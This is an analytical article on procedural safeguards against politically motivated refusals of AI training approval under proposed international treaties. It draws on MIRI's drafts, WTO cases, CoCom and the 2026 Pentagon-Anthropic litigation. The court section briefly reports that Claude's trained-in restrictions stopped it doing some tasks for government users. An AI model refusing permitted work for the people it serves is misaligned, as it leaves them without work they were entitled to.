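# Rules against politically motivated denial of AI training approval

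## How two approvals for one training run would work

Rules against politically motivated denial of AI training approval are procedural safeguards for a form of international regulation that does not yet exist. Several researchers have proposed that developers should need permission before they train a powerful AI model, and some would require permission from abroad as well as at home. A foreign government could then hold back a rival country's companies by denying permission, and claim that its reason was safety. The safeguards that would make this harder include a duty to give written reasons, the exclusion of reviewers with a stake in the outcome, equal treatment of developers from every state, and an appeal to people outside the body that refused. No one has yet tried these rules on AI, but states have tried versions of them in international trade, foreign investment, arms control, and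 deep-sea mining, where the International Seabed Authority awards the contracts.

### Training runs, compute thresholds and the two keys

A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's parameters, the numbers (hundreds of billions or more in a large model) that determine how it behaves. The term covers both the first large run that creates a model and the later rounds in which a developer adjusts it. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

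The amount of computation used in training is a proxy for how dangerous a system might be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before the run. A fixed computation threshold also becomes more permissive over time, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about threefold each year, according to an estimate they cite. Somebody therefore needs the power to lower the threshold.

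Under a two-key system, a training run above the threshold may not start without two approvals. The national key is approval by the regulator in the developer's own state, called the applicant state. The international key is approval by an international body or foreign inspectors. A rival state is one that competes with the applicant state in AI and has influence over the international key.

One reason to require international approval as well as national approval is that a national regulator answers to a government that may want its own companies to win. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that states will want assurance that others keep to the same standards and do not undercut them. People in any country can use a model that is online, so the harm may also occur far from the regulator who allowed it. Trager, Harack and colleagues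 (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, recall that Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared its inspections of civilian nuclear facilities to those of an elevator company, and observed that a sign from the owner of the house might not have the same credibility.

Scher and colleagues want the check to come before training because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every use and every copy of it.

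Trager and colleagues also want the decision rules of any new AI organization to guard against its use for political ends. They warn that states may try to learn a competitor's secrets through the monitoring, as observers believe some did through the IAEA. The interests of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council mostly aligned on nuclear power and aviation but diverge on AI, so whoever controls the international approval is quite likely to be a competitor of the applicant.

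### A council of two: the agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published two draft treaties that spell out approval rules. Scher and colleagues, who work there, wrote the later one. Both drafts ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, with narrow exemptions. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the leading companies could not train their current models under either draft, no matter who approved. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit is 10²³ FLOP. Developers need no permission below 10²² FLOP, which is about a week of computing on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. International approval applies to runs between that threshold and the upper limits.

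Article III of the November agreement creates an Executive Council, which acts by consensus and has two initial members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body sits beneath the council. The two states jointly appoint its Director-General, and either state can veto the body's decisions.

Suppose a US company wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. On 1,000 H100 chips, at the efficiency the drafters assume, training would take about six days. Under Article IV, the US government must first report the run to the Technical Body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The staff examine this material under supervision and may ask for more. If they judge their access insufficient, they may deny the run. China can do little alone at this stage, because the United States could veto a denial it thought unfounded.

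China's first power of its own is a veto over new techniques. A run in this band may use only methods on a whitelist that the Technical Body keeps, and either council member can veto an addition. If the company's method is new and China vetoes it, the company has to redesign the run or give it up.

Next, inspectors representing the United States and China must be physically present at the facility, and both must approve in writing before training begins. Either "may withhold approval or require modifications". Article IV gives the inspectors one specific task, to check the code against the whitelist, but it does not limit refusals to that ground. It also sets no deadline, so an inspector can block training by never signing. The US veto cannot override a Chinese inspector's refusal, because it applies to decisions of the Technical Body and the refusal is China's own decision.

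A run is harder to block for political reasons once it has started. The Technical Body can order a pause until it considers the run safe to continue, but the United States could veto the order. The Director-General can also lower the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, which might put a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP over the legal limit. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless both council members agree to keep it.

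If the United States believes that China refused for political reasons, it can complain under Article XI. China then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification. If that does not settle the matter, it goes to the Executive Council, where China holds one of the two seats and can block any decision. Since China would be judging a complaint against itself, it is hard to accept the council as the neutral arbitrator that MIRI's *Summary* says it could be.

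A Chinese company's application goes through the same steps with the roles reversed. US inspectors in a Chinese data center may decline to sign, the United States can veto a new technique, and a Chinese complaint ends at a council that cannot act without US consent. On paper, the rules treat both countries identically. This symmetry creates the draft's only real restraint, which is each state's fear that the other will retaliate with a refusal of its own.

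This works best when training matters about equally to both states. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the US lead in AI. A state that was behind, or that had less use for models of this size, could refuse its competitor's runs and lose little when the competitor did the same. Mutual refusal also wouldn't undermine the treaty's main purpose, since the drafters want less training. They would probably consider wrongly refusing a run a much less serious mistake than wrongly approving one.

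Developers elsewhere would be in a weaker position. A French or Indian company would need approval from two foreign governments, while its own government would have no seat on the council and nothing comparable to withhold in return.

### A council of fifteen: the draft treaty of September 2025

MIRI's earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters warn that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, and they leave much of the detail to annexes that they do not write out. The draft has the same limits on training as the later agreement, but its institutions are quite different.

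Here an International Superintelligence Agency holds the international key. Its Executive Council has fifteen members, each with one vote and no veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold designated seats, and the other ten rotate among states elected for two-year terms, with geography taken into account. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General does the daily work.

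The US company's application again begins with a report from its own government. In practice, this gives the US government a national key, because it can keep an application from reaching the agency by not filing it. Agency staff then review the code and have supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the application counts as approved, a rule lawyers call tacit approval. The company does not need a Chinese inspector's signature.

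This protection is limited. The agency can extend the deadline by giving notice that it needs more time, and under Article IV these extensions "are not limited". A reviewer could therefore send such notices indefinitely, and even one extra month is a long wait for a run that takes six days to compute. The applicant state may appeal "excessive delays" to the Director or the Executive Council, but the draft does not define "excessive". The Director heads the staff who caused the delay. The council is a political body that includes both the applicant and its rival, and the rival keeps its vote on the appeal.

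The appeal covers only delay. Article IV names one ground for denial, insufficient access to the data, and leaves that to the agency's discretion. It provides no appeal against a denial or an order to pause a run that has begun. Article XI doesn't fit well, because it lets one state raise a concern about another, and the denial would come from the agency. A reviewer who wanted to obstruct a competitor would therefore be safer denying approval than delaying it.

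A rival state would have to work through the Director-General, the staff who review applications, and other governments on the council. The table shows how many council members, including the rival, would need to withhold their votes to stop a decision when every member takes part.

| Decision | Agreement of November 2025 (2 members) | Draft treaty of September 2025 (15 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the Director-General | 1 | 6 |
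| Exempting a class of runs from the limits | 1 | 6 |
| Ruling that a delay is excessive | no such appeal | 8 |
| Finding that another state broke the rules | 1 | 8 |

Six members could also halt all business by staying away, since the treaty council needs ten present. A large power with allies and money to lend could assemble six without much difficulty. Under this draft, a state would be slower and less certain to block an applicant this way than through a Chinese or American inspector refusing to sign, but its role would also be harder to trace.

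The same formal rules apply to a Chinese application, but the politics differ. Britain and France, both treaty allies of the United States, hold two of the five designated seats. To sustain an excessive delay against a Chinese company, the United States would need both allies and five of the ten elected members. China, with Russia's support, would need six of the ten to do the same to a US company. The difference is small, but Chinese negotiators would certainly notice it.

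The earlier draft protects applicants' secrets better. Its agency keeps the details of a declared run confidential unless it finds a violation. Under the November agreement, the Technical Body passes everything it receives to the United States and China, so each time an applicant applies, it reveals to its competitor how it trains its models.

### Reasons, recusal and outside appeal in the two drafts

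Neither set of approval rules requires an explanation for a denial or the recusal of a person or state with an interest in the outcome. The November agreement requires an interested state to take part, since a US application cannot succeed without a Chinese inspector's signature. Complaints and appeals stay inside the institutions that the treaties create. The commentary on Article XI of the November agreement cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the article's model and notes that states can take disputes under that convention to the International Court of Justice, but the article omits that step. MIRI's own summary of all fifteen articles also mentions none of these safeguards for applicants.

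The drafts do contain such rules for other purposes. Under Article XII of both drafts, a state that attacks a data center to prevent superintelligence must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. Under Article X, inspectors who visit a suspected secret site need the approval of both the inspected state and the state that asked for the visit. A government would therefore have to justify a missile strike publicly, but could refuse a training run without giving reasons. Part of the reason is surely that the drafts are only sketches, and an annex could add the missing rules. Scher and colleagues do remark that overzealous actors, if left unchecked, could impose misguided restrictions for little benefit, but they are discussing amendments to the treaty, not single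 applications.

### Certifying states instead of runs

One way to avoid politically motivated refusals of training runs is to have no international body decide on individual runs. Trager and colleagues proposed such a system in August 2023. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions whose laws and enforcement meet an international standard, and each state's own regulator would license runs, companies and data centers. They took the idea partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for pilots' licenses and national authorities issue the licenses. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips to those states.

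In such a system, a rival state could block a training run only by getting the whole country's certificate withheld or withdrawn. That would be conspicuous and would require a case against the country's entire regulatory system, but if it succeeded it would hurt every AI company there. The arrangement also keeps trade secrets in the country, because foreign officials need not look inside the leading companies. However, it gives other states weaker assurance, because they must trust the national regulator between reviews, and much of the demand for international approval came from distrust of that regulator. Scher and colleagues object more fundamentally that nobody, including national regulators and international standards bodies, yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so a certificate could not show that a run was safe.

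Belfield's September 2024 proposal lies between the two. National regulators would at first ask for notice of the largest training runs, then for a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps for advance approval. An International AI Agency would write common standards and monitor whether companies and computing clusters comply. Belfield describes the difference from the jurisdictional model as a matter of degree. The agency's leverage would come from access to chips, because states that failed to meet its standards could not import the most advanced ones. These chips go out of date so fast that no country can rely on a stockpile for long.

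Belfield doubts that China would join such an agency, citing general antagonism, Chinese objections to US export controls, and Western fear of espionage. He thinks a club of US allies is more likely. With such a club, a rival could hardly block an American run. The risk would fall on Chinese developers, because a body in which China had no vote would decide whether they could buy chips. Of the proposals considered here, only MIRI's two drafts contain an international key in the strict sense, meaning foreign or international approval of each run.

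### What exists in late 2026

No international body approves training runs. National approval has more to build on, including the US review of new models in 2026. Governments signed a multilateral agreement on an AI organization in July 2026. The two governments that would matter most to international approval have begun to talk, but about much smaller things.

The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By September, officials had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States ended later that month with two commitments: a dialogue on the risks and benefits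 of AI, with a round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). The White House announced the same two points under the name of a "Super Intelligence" dialogue (text reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had been launched (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

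MIRI's staff have sketched six stages leading to their agreement, which give some idea of how far off it is. The second stage includes secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs, but the September commitments don't include advance notice. Negotiated limits come at the third stage, and inspectors with the power to refuse come at the fourth.

Each government already suspects that the other uses talk of safety to gain an advantage. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from the week before the state visit, describes President Trump warning that regulation would help China overtake the United States. It also covers the response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for slower AI development and cooperation with China but also urged the United States to keep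 its restrictions on chip sales to that country. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. An American inspector's refusal to sign for a Chinese training run would draw a worse reaction, even if the inspector's concern was sincere. Safeguards would therefore have to protect honest refusals from this suspicion as well as expose dishonest ones.

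### Two places where states already argue about pretexts

Most of the experience with such safeguards comes from trade and investment law. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main global treaties on trade and has 166 members. Its rules on goods date from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which became part of the WTO's founding treaty in 1994. Members may restrict imports to protect health or national security, but their trading partners often suspect that the real aim is to protect domestic producers. Only governments can bring complaints. A panel, normally of three people, then decides whether the restriction broke the rules. If the losing government does not change its conduct, the complaining government may get permission to raise trade barriers in return. The 1994 treaty also created an Appellate Body to review points of law, but it has had too few members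 to hear cases since December 2019.

In investor-state arbitration, a foreign company sues a government directly. Governments consent to this in investment treaties, most of them between two states, in which each promises the other's investors fair treatment and compensation for expropriation. The tribunal usually has three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and the third, who presides, is commonly chosen jointly or by an outside institution. Many cases run under the rules of the World Bank Group's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes. A tribunal that finds a breach normally orders the government to pay damages but leaves the disputed decision in place. The company does not need its own government to take up the case, which helps when that government wants to avoid a quarrel. But existing treaties have a gap for a two-key system. They protect investments in the territory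 of the state that did the harm, and a US company that trains its models in the United States may have no investment in China for a Chinese refusal to damage.

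## What makes a denial political

A denial is political if the reviewers would have approved the training run within a reasonable time had they not wanted to hold back the applicant state. This comparison keeps the reviewers, the run, the evidence and the treaty's safety standard the same, and removes only that motive. A delay also counts as a denial if it has the same effect as a refusal.

This definition excludes denials that result from honest strictness or honest error. A cautious reviewer who would refuse the same run to a company from any country is not holding back anyone in particular, even if most other experts would have approved it. If a reviewer misreads the code and refuses a harmless run, someone should correct the mistake, but they don't need to prove a bad motive to do so.

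Open retaliation is political because it holds the applicant back until the applicant's government changes some policy. It involves no pretext, since the retaliating state gives its real reason. A denial can also involve a pretext without being political. A government that learned of a danger from a spy might cite a different danger to protect the spy, but it would still be refusing for safety reasons.

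Mixed motives are probably the usual case, and investment tribunals have encountered them in disputes over permits that officials refused under political pressure. An official may fear a training run and also be pleased to stop a rival country's company. Under the definition, the denial is political only if the fear alone would not have led to it. Suppose the official would have asked a neutral country's company for one more safety test but refuses the rival's company outright. That refusal is political even though the fear was real, because the fear alone would have led only to another test.

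### Purpose, effect and cause

A purpose test depends on what the reviewers were trying to do. They sometimes state their purpose in a speech or memo, but more often an appeal body has to infer it from timing, skipped steps or changing explanations. In a 1996 dispute over Japan's taxes on spirits, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to consider what legislators had wanted and looked for a protective aim in the design of the tax. One weakness of a purpose test is that officials learn not to state their purpose. Another is that officials with a bad purpose can still make the right decision.

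An effect test compares how a body treats applicants from different states. It doesn't require knowing the reviewers' motives, but it does require many comparable cases. Suppose an international body reviews ten American and ten Chinese applications of equal risk, and refuses four of the American ones and one of the Chinese. If nationality played no part, chance alone would produce a split at least that bad for the Americans about 15% of the time. Four American refusals and no Chinese ones would be stronger evidence, because chance would produce that split about 4% of the time. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so collecting twenty applications might take years, and the applications would not be equally risky.

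A "but for" test asks whether the denial would have happened without the political aim. It matches the definition, but nobody can observe what would have happened. US courts handle this problem in retaliation cases by dividing the burden of proof. The complainant must show that a forbidden motive played a substantial part, and the government must then show that it would have made the same decision anyway. In a dispute over a training run, the applicant state would bring evidence of purpose and unequal effect, and the refusing state would then have to show that the safety ground was enough by itself. This seems the best way to combine the three tests. It excuses a reviewer who had a sound ground and a bad motive, but denying the run is still right because the reviewer's motive doesn't change how dangerous the run is.

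### Four hard cases

| Case | Purpose | Unequal effect | "But for" causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere safety objection that also helps the objector | Not political | Looks political | Not political, if the reviewer would refuse anyone |
| Endless requests for more data | Unclear | Political, if others' applications move faster | Political, if a neutral reviewer would have decided by now |
| Denial in open reply to chip export controls | Political | Political | Political |
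| A sound ground the rival never applies to its own laboratories | Suspicious | Political | Depends on how the rival treats third countries |

Suppose a Chinese inspector finds that the training data for an American model include detailed work on making viruses spread more easily, and sincerely refuses to sign. Chinese companies gain a few months as a result. An effect test alone would classify almost every refusal between competitors as political, because each one helps the side that refuses. The case is harder if the inspector believes in the danger partly because the belief is convenient. Nobody has lied, but the refusal is still political if the same inspector, with no national interest at stake, would have found the evidence too weak. An appeal panel could hardly detect this from the inspector's motives, so it would have to judge how strong the evidence was.

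Reviewers can stop a training run by endlessly requesting data, which leaves no decision for anyone to examine. Each request may be reasonable on its own. An appeal body can compare the applicant's wait with that of other applicants and check what the reviewers did with the answers. Reviewers are probably stalling if they receive the training logs and ask for the same logs in another format a month later, but probably not if they ask about a problem they found in the logs.

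China might also refuse every American run and say publicly that it will keep doing so until the United States lifts its export controls on AI chips. This refusal would be political by all three tests, so the argument would be about whether it was justified. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state may suspend obligations to another state in response to a breach by that state. Export controls are a breach only if a treaty forbids them. Chinese officials would reasonably find it unfair if an AI treaty protected American training runs but did not cover American chip controls, so negotiators may have to deal with both together.

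The double standard is the hardest of the four. An American inspector refuses a Chinese run because thieves could easily steal the finished model from the data center, while the US regulator approves American runs in buildings that are no better guarded. The danger is real, so an appeal body that checked only whether the stated reason was true would uphold the refusal. How the United States treats third countries is better evidence of its motive. If it lets a French company train under the same conditions, its objection to the Chinese run is probably political. If it refuses all foreigners, it may be protecting its lead, or it may trust its own guards more than other people's. Whatever the motive, approving the Chinese run would add another model that thieves could steal, so it would be safer to hold the American laboratories to the same rule.

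### CoCom: a veto among allies

States have some experience with foreign vetoes over computer sales. In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep goods of military value from the Soviet bloc. It operated in Paris until 1994 under an informal agreement, not a treaty. Members kept common lists of embargoed goods. A government could request an exception for a company that wanted to sell a listed item, but the other members had to agree unanimously, so any one of them could block the sale.

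West European officials and companies complained that the United States used this power, and its slow reviews, to protect American sales. In one dispute, the British company ICL wanted to sell two large computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The United States held up the sale, then allowed it in 1971 after the British accepted safeguards on how the institute would use the machines. An effect test would count against the American objection, because ICL competed with IBM. But the objection was also plausible on security grounds, since the same computers could have done weapons calculations.

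Overall, the evidence for a commercial motive is weak. US controls on American exporters were generally stricter than CoCom's, and American companies complained that they lost orders to Europeans as a result. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington stopped supporting exceptions for major sales to the Soviet Union, and this policy bound American companies too. But the United States had been the heaviest user of exceptions during the 1970s, which made its objections to other countries' requests harder to accept. Because CoCom kept its proceedings confidential, neither the allies nor the Americans could show whether a particular objection was commercial.

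### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 two US courts considered whether the government had used a security label to punish an AI company. The case concerned government purchasing, not permission to train, but the judges had to distinguish a security reason from a political one, as an appeal body for training runs would. The case is separate from the June 2026 export-control order on the same company's models.

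Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the background in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and forbade defense contractors to do any business with it. The designation became formal on March 3.

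The department acted under two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. The case before Lin concerned section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. On August 27 she held that this language refers to covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

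Much of her evidence came from the government's own documents. The whole justification was in a four-page memorandum, prepared one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote it, was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, although the department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. In the memorandum, he linked the rise in risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 17 Michael declared that the company's leaders might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and cited only the risk in future updates. The department said no milder measure was available, but its documents did not discuss any.

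Officials had also acted as if they did not believe in the danger. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Just after the designation, Michael told the company that a deal was very close.

Lin then asked whether the department would have acted the same way without Anthropic's public criticism. The government argued that a quiet refusal would have created the same risk. Lin was not persuaded. The restrictions had been in place for two years without any recorded concern, and the department now said that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract's terms, so signing would not have removed the supposed danger. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the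 America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The second designation rested on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law that only a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, may review. That court ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that a dispute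 had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad. The government did not have to show a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also excused the lack of advance notice because the company had since had a chance to respond and had failed to change the Secretary's mind.

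The majority's reasoning on retaliation, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Negotiations continued even after the company's chief executive published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin had read Hegseth's angry post of February 27 as an attack on Anthropic's public stance, but Katsas found that, "for all its flourishes", it was about the contract.

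Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from neighboring words such as "sabotage" that "manipulate" required deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. She did not address the question of retaliation.

The two courts answered different questions about the statutes, and according to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower definition. They disagreed about motive, though they were considering largely the same question and the same events. Lin, however, was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which are harder to explain as the result of a failed negotiation.

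They also reasoned differently about cause. The majority's timeline is good evidence that the department would not have excluded Anthropic if the company had signed. It doesn't show whether the department would have excluded a company that refused quietly, because an event can have two necessary causes. Lin asked whether it would have, as a "but for" test of retaliation requires. The majority's conclusion is right if the refusal alone would have been enough, and its reading of Hegseth's post somewhat supports that.

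On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Congress's discussions of the 2018 law point to different threats from those the majority had in mind. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, only the designation under the 2018 law stands, not the one under section 3252.

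An AI treaty that allowed refusal for any risk that a model might be "manipulated" would risk the same result as the 2018 law. That ground applies to almost any model, so a state could nearly always cite a lawful reason for refusing. If the grounds were narrow, an appeal body could check whether they were met before it had to judge anyone's motives.

### The argument for safeguards

The argument for adding safeguards to an international key has four premises. The first is that states will not accept a key that rivals can abuse, and the second is that rivals have the motive and the means to abuse it. The third is that procedure exposes pretext or makes it damaging to use. The fourth is that the benefits of the safeguards outweigh the loss of safety they cause.

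States sometimes accept a rival's veto, which counts against the first premise. Any of five powers can block the UN Security Council, and CoCom's members accepted an American veto for more than forty years. But a Security Council veto mostly prevents collective action and does not stop work in a country's own laboratories. CoCom's members were allies with a common enemy, and no treaty prevented them from going ahead with a sale. An international key would let a competitor stop a country's most important AI projects at home. Belfield doubts that China would join even an agency without that power. The premise could still fail if governments became so afraid of AI that they accepted almost any terms. Safeguards would then do less to bring states into the treaty, though they might keep states in it once the fear had faded.

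States have a fairly clear motive to deny a rival approval for AI training. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Under MIRI's November agreement, a state could pursue such a lead by withholding approval for a rival's training. Fear of retaliation may still deter it, but only if the rival can recognize a hostile refusal. If the pretext is good, the rival must either accept the refusal or retaliate on suspicion, which will sometimes punish an honest inspector.

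The third premise is more doubtful. Officials who must write reasons will learn to write convincing ones, so rules may only produce better pretexts. The Anthropic cases give some support to both sides. Lin could find that the stated reason was a pretext because the law required a written determination and the government had to produce its documents, which let her compare dates and explanations. But the department won in the other court on much the same conduct. Such rules probably work best against a government that acts in a hurry. A patient government could prepare its file before it refused. It would still have to invent a technical objection that experts could check and apply it in later cases, including those of its own companies, which it could avoid if it didn't have to give reasons.

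The fourth premise faces the most serious objection. A wrongly refused run costs a developer some months and money, while a wrongly approved one might do harm that nobody can undo. Any rule that makes refusal harder will sometimes let a dangerous run through. The reply is that a treaty protects nobody if the main AI powers stay out of it. Let p₀ be the chance that they join without safeguards and p₁ the chance that they join with them, and let L be the share of the treaty's protection that the safeguards give away. The expected protection is p₀ without safeguards and p₁(1 − L) with them, so safeguards are worth having when

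L < 1 − p₀/p₁.

As a hypothetical example, if safeguards raised the chance of joining from 30% to 50%, they would be worth having even if they reduced the protection by up to 40%. If they raised the chance only from 45% to 50%, the largest acceptable reduction would be 10%.

The premise therefore holds for only some safeguards. Requiring written reasons weakens oversight very little, as does allowing an appeal while the run stays stopped. Tacit approval could weaken it a great deal, because a run that nobody had checked would be approved if an overworked reviewer missed the deadline.

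## The duty to give written reasons

Under a duty to give written reasons, whoever refuses to approve a training run must tell the applicant which rule the run failed, which facts show the failure, and how those facts led to the refusal.

A treaty could require written reasons without the duties that often accompany them, which are publication, a hearing, and disclosure of evidence. An agency can send its reasons to the applicant in confidence instead of publishing them. A hearing lets the applicant answer objections before the decision. Disclosure gives the applicant the material behind the reasons, such as test results or an intelligence report. Without a duty to disclose, a government that relies on secrets can state a fact in its letter without handing over the proof.

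Written reasons make it harder for reviewers to change their justification later. An inspector who has refused a run because the data center is badly guarded cannot easily defend the refusal later by complaining about the training data. Since the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery*, US courts have upheld a federal agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. In the Anthropic case, Pentagon officials had put both versions of their account of the danger in writing, so Judge Lin could see that it had changed within a week.

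Written reasons also make it possible to compare decisions, provided that reviewers explain their approvals too. A Chinese company that fails because of weak guards would want to know whether an American company passed with the same guards, and an approval without reasons doesn't show what the reviewers thought of them. For most companies, the practical benefit is simply that they can fix the problem and apply again once they know what it is.

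Finally, an appeal panel needs something to check. Without reasons, it must either trust the reviewers completely or repeat the safety assessment itself.

### Shrimp and sea turtles

The best-known international ruling on missing reasons concerns a US ban on shrimp imports. Shrimp trawlers also catch and drown sea turtles, so the United States required its own trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, trapdoors in the net that let turtles escape. A 1989 law, Section 609, extended this policy to other countries. From May 1991 it banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm sea turtles, unless the US government certified the exporting country. A country could qualify if its fishing posed no threat to turtles, or if its turtle protection program and its rate of catching turtles were comparable to those of the United States.

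India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand began a complaint at the WTO in October 1996. The WTO's *United States* (1998), the Appellate Body's report on the dispute, describes how certification worked. Officials from the State Department and the fisheries service made their own inquiries, and an applicant country had no formal opportunity to be heard or to answer arguments against it. Nobody wrote a reasoned decision for either approvals or refusals. The department published a list of approved countries in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, and a refused country found out by not seeing its name there. Australia, Pakistan and Tunisia were among the countries refused, and they had no procedure for review or appeal.

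The Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim and that the ban fell within a treaty exception for conserving natural resources. But a government may not use that exception to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, and the Appellate Body found both kinds of discrimination. It called the certification process "singularly informal and casual" and said that exporting countries could not be certain that officials were applying the rules fairly. Governments must meet minimum standards of fairness even when they administer ordinary trade rules, so the Appellate Body thought it reasonable to require rigorous fairness from a government claiming an exception. The complaining countries did not have to prove that any US official had a bad motive.

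The discrimination was partly in how long countries had to adapt. Fourteen countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to introduce the devices. In December 1995 a US court ordered the government to apply the ban worldwide by May 1, 1996, which gave everyone else four months. The detailed guidelines came out twelve days before the deadline. India told the Appellate Body that it had about 47,000 mechanized nets.

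The United States said the devices were at an early stage when the first group started and had since improved. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because governments still had to pass laws, organize enforcement and equip hundreds or thousands of boats. The United States also could not blame its court, because a state is responsible for all branches of its government. The fourteen countries had also received more technical help, and the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporters but not with the four that complained.

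The United States rejected shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats that caught it had used turtle excluder devices. The WTO judges found this hard to reconcile with the stated aim of saving turtles, and it suggested to them that the real concern was to make other governments adopt American regulations.

In response to these findings, the State Department proposed new procedures in March 1999 and issued the final version that July. The *Revised Guidelines for the Implementation of Section 609 of Public Law 101-162* (1999) set a yearly timetable. A country applies by September 1. US officials try to visit before March, and they end each visit with a meeting about any deficiencies. By March 15 the department writes to every country that seems likely to fail, explains why, and suggests how it could still qualify. The country can send more information by April 15 and ask for a meeting.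 By May 1 the department gives its decision in writing, and a refusal must again include the reasons and the steps the country still needs to take. A refused country may ask for reconsideration at any time. If a visit shows that it has corrected the problem, the department must certify it immediately.

Under the new guidelines, a country also no longer had to require the devices if it could show that another program protected turtles about as well. Malaysia still objected, because the United States had kept the ban and continued to set the standard alone. The three original panelists rejected the complaint in June 2001, in the WTO's *United States* (2001). They considered the missing hearing, reasons and review separately and found that the United States had corrected each. It had also applied the new standard flexibly, for example by admitting shrimp from Australia's Spencer Gulf once Australia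 had shown that turtles were extremely rare there. On the unequal deadlines, the panelists said that the United States could not go back and change them. Malaysia had by then had more than four years to adapt, and it had never applied for certification.

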